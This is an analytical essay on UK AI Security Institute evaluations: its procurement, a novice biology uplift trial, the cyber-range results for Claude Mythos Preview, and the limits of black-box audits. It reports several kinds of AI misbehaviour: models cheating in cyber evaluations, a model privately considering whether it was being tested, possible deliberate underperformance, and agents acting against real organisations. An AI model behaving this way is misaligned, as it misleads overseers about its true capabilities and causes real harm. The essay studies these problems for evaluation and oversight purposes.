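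Outside suppliers also have skills that the institute needs only occasionally. For example, it may need a chemist to grade answers for a few weeks, which would not justify a year-round job. In DSIT's *AISI Industry Day* (2025), an invitation to suppliers, the institute asked for people who could run studies with volunteers, train models further to draw out their abilities, or build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. New suppliers may also bring new methods, and the institute argues that the science of evaluation improves when more groups try different approaches.

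The institute also has good reasons to keep work in-house. Developers share unreleased models with it voluntarily, and every contractor who sees one is another possible source of a leak. Under the proposed framework, suppliers would have handled material marked official-sensitive, a fairly low level of protection, so the institute would presumably have kept its most secret work for its own staff. Employees are also closer to the people who make decisions. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment page for its cyber and autonomous systems team, advertises "direct lines to No. 10".

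Even if it bought every test, UK AISI would need expert staff to write specifications and notice poor work. Without them, it could come to depend on a supplier that knows the project better than it does. A milder form of this dependence may have arisen in June 2026, when DSIT awarded a short-term contract to Avella Security, which was already providing security and programme support to the institute (DSIT, 2026). The department said the work needed immediate continuity. That is a reasonable ground, but it would apply to almost any supplier in the middle of a job.

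### Judging the work after delivery

Economists use the term "credence goods" for purchases whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. After a car repair, for example, the driver knows that the car now runs, but not whether it needed the new part.

A bought evaluation has the same problem. Suppose a supplier delivers 40 cyber tasks and a new model solves four. The model may be weak, the testing may have been weak, or some tasks may be faulty and impossible to solve. If the model solves 36, it may be a capable attacker, or its developer may have trained it on web pages that contain the answers. The buyer can't tell which from the score alone, and the supplier that wrote the tasks has little reason to look for faulty tasks or leaked answers.

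The institute can reduce the uncertainty, at a cost. Human experts can attempt the tasks first, to show that they can be solved and roughly how hard they are. Staff can read the model's attempts to see where it went wrong. Two suppliers can independently build tests of the same capability, and if the results disagree, at least one test is flawed. None of these checks shows that success in the test predicts success against a real water company. That requires evidence from real attacks, which is scarce, or from realistic simulations, which are expensive. UK AISI's agenda includes building such simulations and comparing models with human experts. A separate team checks its colleagues' claims and statistics.

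According to DSIT's *Justification* (2025), the institute paid SaferAI, an organisation based in Paris, £63,542.92 in October 2025 to review how the institute assesses risk. That is about a thousandth of the institute's annual budget. Its willingness to pay for criticism counts in its favour, but it chose SaferAI without a competition, on the ground that for technical reasons nobody else could do the work. If it keeps the review private, outsiders won't know whether SaferAI found serious faults or whether the institute corrected them.

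When quality is hard to measure, a buyer may measure something else. The performance indicators that DSIT published for the Centre for AI Measurement include at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint projects or industry events. Anyone can check those numbers, but the centre could meet them with research that nobody uses. The notices for the institute's own contracts give the price, but to judge value for money an auditor would also need to see the delivered work, how often staff used it and what it would have cost to do in-house.

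### A small market

The 18 bids for the cyber partnership suggest that a large contract can attract real competition, though they do not show how many of the bidders could have done the work well. DSIT received only two bids for the contract to recruit people for studies, and it gave several of the specialised jobs to a single supplier without inviting others. The institute evidently thought the market was too small, because in December 2024 DSIT gave the consultancy Capgemini £1.875 million for a little over three months' work, partly to stimulate the market for AI safety research (DSIT, 2025).

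A small market creates conflicts of interest even if everyone in it is honest. Governments and frontier developers need much the same testing skills, so a company that hopes to work for OpenAI later may hesitate to design a government test that embarrasses OpenAI. The company might also sell similar tasks to the government and the developer. If the developer has used those tasks to prepare its model, the model will score better than it should. Government funding makes these conflicts less severe than when the developer pays the assessor directly, but doesn't remove them.

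Suppliers can also influence the questions they are paid to answer. If a company helps to decide which capabilities are dangerous, it may favour those that it knows how to test, and then bid for the contract to test them. A supplier with a long relationship with the institute may also find it harder to say that the institute's approach is wrong. While RAND Europe held the infrastructure contract, it was also the institute's research partner. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes crisis exercises for German, Dutch and French officials that the two organisations developed with Mila, a Canadian research institute. There is no sign that this partnership affected RAND Europe's work, and a partner probably understands the institute's needs better than a stranger would.

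The usual remedy is to make bidders disclose their other clients. A buyer can also bar them from selling the same test twice and keep those who define a risk from bidding to measure it. When only a handful of companies understand the subject, the last rule could exclude the best of them. DSIT confirmed in its notice for the Centre for AI Measurement that it had prepared a conflicts assessment, but did not publish the contents there. Its notices for the institute's contracts do not list the suppliers' other clients, so readers cannot tell how common such conflicts are.

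It is also hard to find out what the government did with the work. The infrastructure study may be the best one to watch, because DSIT named the kinds of bodies meant to use it. Judging by the American cities, whether they do will depend largely on whether regulators can fit RAND Europe's methods into their existing inspections.

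## A commissioned laboratory trial of whether chatbots help novices

Making a dangerous virus takes practical skill as well as knowledge, and most people acquire that skill through years of supervised laboratory work. The British government worries that AI models could make some of this training unnecessary. UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* warned that some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding.

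To find out whether chatbots help novices, researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with other tools alone. They usually run a randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns participants to work with or without the model. With enough participants, the groups will be similar in talent and motivation, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. A model's score on a biology test doesn't show how much it helps people, because someone still has to do the laboratory work.

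### What the British government bought

In August 2024, DSIT hired Imperial College Projects to run a laboratory trial for £210,280.96, after receiving two bids. According to DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024), people with varying levels of biology expertise would attempt a task with the help of internet search, a leading chatbot or a human expert. Including a human expert is useful because officials can compare the chatbot's help with a more familiar kind. DSIT did not identify the task in the notice, but it was presumably harmless.

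Neither DSIT nor UK AISI appears to have published the result separately. One passage in the trends report may draw on the trial, though it does not mention Imperial. UK AISI wrote that in its internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates there and did not say how novices did without a model. The link with heavier use is weak evidence that the model helped, since determined people may both ask more questions and do better work. UK AISI said it aimed to release more of this research later.

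UK AISI did publish a number for a written task. Non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recreating a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as almost five times more likely. But odds are successes divided by failures, so the ratio of odds is close to the ratio of success rates only when success is rare. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying that by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, which is a success rate of 54 per cent, or 2.7 times as high.

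A year after the Imperial contract, DSIT paid for uplift studies on a larger scale. Its £5 million contract with Prolific, an American company that recruits research participants, covers about 20 uplift studies averaging 200 participants, who each spend about four hours. DSIT also wanted 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects its users, most with around 1,000 people, so only part of the £5 million is for uplift (DSIT, 2025). Four hours is enough for a written plan or a computer exercise, but not for laboratory work that takes weeks.

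The government has also paid for research on whether AI helps people carry out cyber attacks. DSIT awarded RAND Europe £692,955 for a series of studies from January to October 2025 (DSIT, 2025). The contract probably funded a trial that UK AISI commissioned from RAND, since the buyer, supplier and subject match. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI tools and set everyone three simulated attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant.

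Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, so Aguirre and colleagues measured the help people get from a model with at least some of its safeguards in place. The study also took 21 months from the close of bidding in August 2024 to RAND's publication of the results. None of the models it tested had been released when bidding closed.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public laboratory trial with grants from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised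 publication, and staff at several AI developers helped with the design.

These connections matter less because outsiders can check the work. The team registered its main measure before the trial began and its analysis plan before learning who was in which group, and it published its code. This partly industry-funded trial is therefore much easier to check than the one that British taxpayers paid for.

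The participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use chatbots before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to a chatbot group and 76 to an internet group. The chatbot group could use the internet and any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers switched off. The internet group had search engines, videos and online textbooks, but the team blocked AI tools.

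Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with a list of goals but no instructions for reaching them, and could try each task as often as they liked. The five tasks used low-risk materials to imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence of steps, and the main measure was whether a participant completed all three. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

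Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives success rates for each task as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people.

| Task | Chatbot group (77 people) | Internet group (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 |
| Growing cells (core) | 53 | 42 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 | 14 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 | 9 |
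| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 |

Four people in the chatbot group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The p-value was 0.76, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four. With so few successes, the results of one or two participants could have changed which group did better.

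### How large an effect the trial could detect

A trial can easily miss a real effect when so few people succeed. Statisticians usually want a trial to have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect it is looking for. For two groups of equal size, the smallest difference that meets this standard is roughly:

p₂ − p₁ = 2.8 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

Here p₁ is the success rate without a chatbot, p₂ is the rate with one, and n is the number of people in each group. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.84, which gives the 80 per cent chance of detection. With p₁ at 0.066 and n at 76, the two sides are equal when p₂ is about 0.22. So the trial could reliably detect a rise from 5 successes to about 17, but not a much smaller one. Hong and colleagues tested only for a benefit, which lowers the required p₂ to about 0.20.

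Given the five successes in the internet group, the chatbot group could have reached statistical significance with 13 successes rather than 17. But if the true success rate with a chatbot were 17 per cent (13 people in 77), the group would fall short of 13 by chance about half the time. The true rate would have to be higher for the trial to reach significance reliably.

From pilot work, the team expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the chatbot group to finish, or about 14 and 31 people. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The trial was large enough to detect the effect the team expected, but novices found the work harder than almost anyone had predicted.

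A trial large enough to detect smaller effects would be difficult to run. By the same formula, detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would take about 320 people in each group, and detecting an increase of 1.4 times would take about 1,600.

### What an official may conclude

The official summary of the main result would be "no significant difference", which is easy to misread as "no uplift". The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with chatbots cutting success by three-quarters or raising it from 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent. It is still evidence against the idea that chatbots in mid-2025 could enable most science students to build a virus in eight weeks.

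An official can also combine the result with an earlier belief, such as the forecasters' expectation that chatbots would multiply the success rate by 2.25 (27 divided by 12). The trial's ratio was 0.79. If the official's uncertainty about the forecast was about as large as the statistical uncertainty in the trial's ratio, Bayesian updating would give the two figures equal weight. Since both are ratios, the right average is the geometric mean, √(2.25 × 0.79), or about 1.3. The official would then expect much less uplift than before, but still some. Some experts did something like this. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the trial's senior authors, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* describes how forecasters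 changed their thinking after learning the result.

The rest of the data suggests that chatbots helped a little. Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a chatbot multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would succeed alone, about 14 would succeed with a chatbot, though the interval runs from 7 to 26. They estimated the probability of any benefit at 85.5 per cent. The team chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less trust than the main result, although other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

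The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the chatbot group had 11 more successes and succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less alike. The team also tested several outcomes without adjusting for their number, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance.

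Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That count overstates the strength of the evidence because the steps are not independent. Someone who starts a task well is likely to count as a success at several later steps too. When the team modelled how far each person got, the probability that chatbots helped ranged from 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task.

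Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the chatbot group became less convinced that the chatbots were helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot.

### A harmless task in place of a dangerous one

Ethics boards would not let students practise making a dangerous virus, so a laboratory trial has to use a proxy, a harmless task that requires similar skills. The proxy may make novices look more capable than they are. Active Site says that the virus in its trial is generally simpler to build than influenza. Participants also had a stocked laboratory, while someone working in secret would first have to obtain the equipment and materials. Finally, participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

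A proxy can also make novices look less capable than they are. The participants were paid volunteers who could work on the tasks for only four hours a day and could not study at home. A determined attacker could spend years on the project and get much better at using a chatbot. In the trial, 40 per cent of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

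It is also unclear how safeguards would affect the results. A public chatbot may help with a harmless task but refuse the dangerous task that the harmless one stands in for, so a trial of the public product would overstate the help available to an attacker. Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, which put them closer to the position of an attacker who has already bypassed those classifiers.

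Critics have also questioned the choice of novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. The objection is strong because someone who can already do most of the work needs much less help to finish it. But a trial with experts would be harder to run. METR points out that experts are difficult to recruit, and that success is harder to define when the task is to design something new. Imperial's trial may have partly met the objection, since its participants were to have varying levels of expertise, but its results have not been published.

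### Cheaper and faster evidence

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. METR estimates that two well-known sets of biology questions cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so the trial was not unusually expensive. According to DSIT's award notice, its contract for chemistry and biology test questions, which also included support for uplift studies, was worth £950,000, more than four times the price of the Imperial trial.

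Question-and-answer benchmarks are faster than trials with people. Once a benchmark exists, testers can run it on every new model before release, while a trial has to start again. Until recently, benchmarks were also good at ruling out danger, because a model that knew less than a specialist probably couldn't replace one. By 2025, however, the best models had exceeded the expert score by up to 60 per cent on UK AISI's two sets of open-ended chemistry and biology questions, where PhD holders scored about 40 to 50 per cent. A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a novice can use it.

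Trials in which people do tasks on a computer are a compromise between a benchmark and a laboratory trial. In January 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* described a study that gave written tasks to 50 biology experts and 50 students, some with a model and some with only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed this comparison.

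The gap between 4.16 on a screen and 1.42 in the laboratory suggests that models help much more with knowing what to do than with doing it. But the two studies used different tasks and participants, which may explain some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues also found that models alone often did better than novices using them. Uplift could therefore rise without any change in the models if people learn to use them better.

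In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. They can do this in the days before a release and follow up a worrying answer straight away, so it is a good way to find out what a determined expert could extract. But it usually has no control group, so it doesn't show how much more the model helps than a search engine would. UK AISI adds that whether a model will answer may not be a good measure of risk, because the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

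An official who has a week to comment on an unreleased model can use benchmarks and red-teaming, but has no time for a new laboratory trial. A trial is more useful for deciding how much weight to give high benchmark scores in general.

### How results go out of date

METR counts four new frontier models released during the eight weeks of Active Site's trial. The chatbot group got access to GPT-5 with about two weeks left and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The group's results therefore reflect a mixture of models, most of them older than the newest on the market. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session.

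No laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026 appears to have reported yet. Of the two closest uplift studies published in 2026, RAND's used models from 2025, and Zhang and colleagues' was done on a screen rather than in a laboratory. Newer models are probably more helpful, so an official should trust the upper end of the trial's estimates less than the lower end. The internet group's results should stay useful for longer. They show how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about, and later trials can use them as a baseline.

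METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do. Developers would rely on the benchmarks between trials. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. That is possible when the developer runs the model on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

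It is also unclear what governments do with the results. According to a RAND-led paper quoted by Signature Science (2026), a company that designs laboratory uplift tests, developers and policymakers increasingly use uplift studies to inform decisions about frontier AI. But no government appears to have publicly linked a decision to Active Site's trial. In its post, METR advises companies to work out in advance which results would make stronger safeguards necessary, and to build those safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Governments could do the same before they commission a trial. For example, if ministers would act on a doubling of novices' success rate, they would need a trial about four times the size of Active Site's.

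## What the British test of Claude Mythos Preview could and could not show

A model can carry out a cyber attack itself, unlike laboratory work, so testers don't need volunteers. They can connect the model to a practice network and measure how far it gets. In April 2026, UK AISI published the results of such a test on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April but decided not to release to the public.

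In its system card, the test report a developer publishes with a new model, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could on its own find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company let a few partners use the model to secure their own systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that sceptics suspected exaggeration. A company that sells AI does have something to gain if people believe its models are alarmingly capable. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says governments thought they needed independent verification.

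### The simulated attack

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results on a cyber range called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to a simulated company network and must complete 32 linked steps to take it over. AISI estimates this would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's card describes what appears to be the same test, without naming the tester, and gives a figure of more than 10 hours, so the estimate of human time is probably rough.

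Mythos Preview finished in 3 of its 10 attempts, and no model had finished before. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Since the three full attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18. Much of the new model's lead therefore came from the attempts that went all the way. (Comparing its seven worst attempts with all of the older model's is unfair to Mythos Preview, so this doesn't mean that the two were nearly equal.)

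The institute also ran capture-the-flag exercises, in which Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. But Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a network that controls industrial equipment.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. A few days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had reported AISI's previous figure for GPT-5.5, 2 of 10. AISI's May post does not explain the change.

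### What ten attempts can establish

Suppose that a model has some fixed chance of finishing the range and that its attempts are independent. Ten attempts are then like ten tosses of a bent coin, and a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time will often give one head or five. Wilson's method, named after the American statistician Edwin Wilson, gives a range of chances that fit the result reasonably well:

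(p + z²/2n ± z × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. If p is 0.3 and n is 10, the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11 to 60 per cent. The table gives the intervals for the results on The Last Ones.

| Model | Attempts finished | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 28% |
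| Mythos Preview, version reported in April | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 6 to 51% |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, version reported in May | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% |

The newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and the older version finished 3 of 10. The intervals for these rates overlap between 31 and 60 per cent, but intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference. If the versions were equally good, the newer one would still have at least six of the nine successes about 18 per cent of the time, so the apparent gain could be due to chance. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the older one never did. This makes an improvement more likely but leaves its size unclear. By the formula used for the laboratory trial, each version would need about 40 attempts to give the test an 80 per cent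 chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 60 per cent.

The same caution applies to the April headline. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had been equally good, Mythos Preview would have had all three successes by chance about one time in ten. The average number of steps and the capture-the-flag results are better evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger, because they reflect more of the models' performance than a count of finished attempts does.

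For some decisions, the width of these intervals hardly matters. An attacker who can try again needs only one success. At a true rate of 30 per cent, five independent attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success, and even at 11 per cent the chance is 44 per cent. An official advising companies on whether to fix weak networks would give the same advice at either rate. But an official deciding whether the newer version needed stricter controls than the older one would need results from many more attempts.

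### Why success and failure are not symmetrical

One genuine success proves that a model can finish the range at least sometimes, but an apparent success may not be genuine. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal through a fault in the test has shown some skill, but perhaps not the skill the testers meant to measure, so someone has to read the records of successful attempts too. A model could also have seen the answers in training, though this is less likely with The Last Ones because Anthropic's card describes the ranges as private.

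Failure proves much less. If a model's true chance of success is p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that would still produce such a run of failures 5 per cent of the time, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For ten failures, the approximation gives an upper limit of 30 per cent, and the exact limit is 26 per cent. So a model that failed all ten attempts might still succeed one time in four. Ruling out a success rate above 3 per cent takes about 100 attempts with no successes, and ruling out a rate above 0.3 per cent takes about 1,000.

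Even 1,000 failures would rule out only bad luck, not weak elicitation, because the testers might have made the same mistake every time. One important choice is how many tokens, or fragments of words, a model may process in each attempt. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. On its shorter tasks, the institute set a limit of 2.5 million so that it could compare models over time. GPT-5.5 failed some of its attempts at one long task under that limit but solved it every time without the limit.

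Test results also depend on the software around the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original setup for The Last Ones as a fairly standard agent (a program that lets a model use tools and see the results) with common security software. Someone who spent months improving the agent could probably get better results from the same model. UK AISI says the simple agent it uses for its shorter tasks understates what models can do.

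Mythos Preview's failure on the Cooling Tower range shows how a failed test can mislead. Anthropic's card presented the failure as a limit on how much the model had improved. The institute was more careful, noting that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test gave little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Within weeks, a newer version finished the range, which overturned the finding without anyone having to train an entirely new model.

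A test that is too easy can also give only a lower bound on a model's ability. The institute estimates a "time horizon" for each model, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. In February it estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its estimate the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. But only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Its time horizon could therefore be far longer than any of the tasks, and the institute could not tell whether progress had really sped up. The institute had also timed experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

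### From a practice network to a real one

The company in The Last Ones is unusually easy to attack. The model starts with access to its network, and nobody is watching for intruders. The network lacks common security software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Anthropic's system card adds that the weaknesses in the ranges, such as outdated software and reused passwords, are common in practice. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

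Defences matter more in a long attack because defenders have many chances to stop it. For example, suppose defenders have a 5 per cent chance of noticing the intruder and locking them out after each of the 32 steps. An attack that would otherwise succeed then gets through only 19 per cent of the time (0.95³²), which reduces a success rate of 30 per cent to about 6 per cent. If the chance of detection is 1 per cent per step, the rate falls only to about 22 per cent. These percentages are invented, and UK AISI's results can't provide the real ones. A model that faces no penalty for setting off alarms has no reason to avoid them, so the number it would have set off in the simulation may be a poor guide to how it would act when alarms mattered.

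Other differences could make real attacks easier than the test. A criminal can choose the weakest of many companies, use more than 100 million tokens and step in when the model gets stuck. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model built on progress a different model had already made in a system, which saved time and money. A test that starts every attempt on a fresh network leaves this out.

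RAND recommends that cyber evaluations include active defenders, and UK AISI is building ranges with monitoring and real-time response. These ranges should give a better estimate, but the institute will have to decide how competent to make the simulated defenders, and real companies vary widely. Testing on live networks would avoid this problem but endanger the networks' owners, as became clear when agents in the institute's July tests acted against real organisations. The institute also plans to track how well AI-assisted searches for security flaws work on real systems, where the owners can give permission.

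### What access the institute had

UK AISI describes its work on Mythos Preview as pre-deployment testing and says it later received a newer version. It also published the number of attempts and the token limits. Anthropic's card says its external partners tested an early version of the model for cyber capabilities "at their discretion", which suggests the company did not choose the questions.

The institute did not disclose in its April post which safeguards were active, whether its staff could read the model's reasoning, how many days they had or whether they saw Anthropic's internal results. According to the card, Anthropic's evaluations used the final model with safeguards unless otherwise stated, but the outside testers had an earlier version, so the card does not settle which safeguards applied to them. If safeguards were active, refusals may have lowered the model's scores. Anthropic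 used its classifiers to monitor requests, not block them, for the partners who received Mythos Preview, but the institute may have had a different arrangement.

In earlier work, the institute could do much more than send questions to a model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave both governments' testers unprotected and helpful-only models, details of how its safeguards worked and direct access to its classifiers' scores. UK AISI likewise described "in-depth model access", including tools that are not public. But that work was meant to find weaknesses in safeguards, and the same terms may not have applied to Mythos Preview.

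The government has chosen to say little about the institute's access to models. In January 2026, an MP asked which developers had let the institute test their latest models before release. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in July he told Parliament that the institute already received early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported.

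Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test, because the range is private and Anthropic controls who may use the model. UK AISI had outside help with its ranges, and thanks the security company SpecterOps for designing and building them. The testimonial appears on *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page where SpecterOps advertises similar ranges to other customers. If those customers include AI developers, the institute has to be sure that they are not buying its own ranges.

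### Whether black-box testing is enough

Everything in the institute's published results could have come from black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that assessors need more. Testers can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss a failure that only an unusual input would trigger. A developer that knows the test can also improve the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. When testers ask a model why it did something, its explanation often doesn't match how it reached its answer.

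Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower illustrates what further access would add. A tester with black-box access sees that the model is stuck and can try other instructions or a larger budget. With grey-box access, the tester might also see the probabilities the model gave to its possible next moves. If the model gave a useful move a 2 per cent chance, it was much closer to continuing than the failed attempts suggest.

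With white-box access, the tester could train Mythos Preview further on similar tasks and see whether it then got past the obstacle. (Casper and colleagues count such training as white-box access, though a developer can also allow it through a controlled interface.) Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but a small amount of new training can bring them back. If a small amount was enough to get Mythos Preview past the obstacle, the model probably had most of the ability already.

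White-box access would also let testers use gradients, which show how a small change to an input or an internal state would change the output. A program can use them to find an input that makes the model fail, whereas a black-box tester has to search largely without that guidance. This is harder with language than with images, since nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. They also describe how researchers developed attacks on open models and then used them successfully on closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Black-box testers can therefore get some of the advantages of white-box methods, but they can't be sure that an attack developed on another model is the strongest one.

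Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might help with questions that behaviour leaves open. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that flatters users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can collect conversations and look for flattery. A white-box tester can also train a simple program to read the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial set of notes, quotes Anthropic's white-box finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

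Finally, Casper and colleagues want assessors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, training data, code and internal test results. For Cooling Tower, Anthropic's records might show that its staff had already found a better way to run the model on such tasks. Such access seems the easiest addition for an institute with little time, because it requires no new experiments.

### Objections to deeper access

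Developers worry that an assessor with white-box access could leak the model or reveal trade secrets. If criminals got a model like Mythos Preview without safeguards, the leak would harm the public as well as the company. Like Charnock and colleagues, Casper and colleagues would keep the weights on the developer's servers or have assessors work on site. They compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors, and with financial auditing, where contracts and professional rules protect confidential information. These precedents show that inspectors can keep secrets, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that how to build a secure and flexible interface is still a research problem.

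*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum for an informative audit, that it works on any kind of model and that its results reflect how the system would actually behave. The last argument is strong for Mythos Preview, because an attack on a company's network does the same damage whichever internal process produced it. But the results reflect real behaviour only if the tested version and its safeguards match the ones people will use, and only for the inputs the testers tried.

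Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability was also immature when they wrote. Researchers had explained in detail how models perform simple tasks, but not how a large model does something as complicated as planning an attack. A search inside a model also gives only a lower bound on its abilities, since a better tool might find more. White-box access would therefore have given the institute more ways to find out that it was wrong, but it would not have turned the failure on Cooling Tower into proof of safety. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that stands to gain from wider access, though this does not affect whether the technical arguments are right.

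Later work supports each side on a different question. When the institute raised its limits on computing power in 2026, the measured ability of models changed, as did the apparent speed of progress at the frontier. With more computing power, black-box testers can therefore correct some of the underestimates that critics blame on limited access. They can also use that power more efficiently, and the institute has released a tool that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are clear. But more attempts will not reveal whether a model is deliberately underperforming. The institute has run exercises to compare ten ways of detecting this, and it has a separate research programme on white-box methods.

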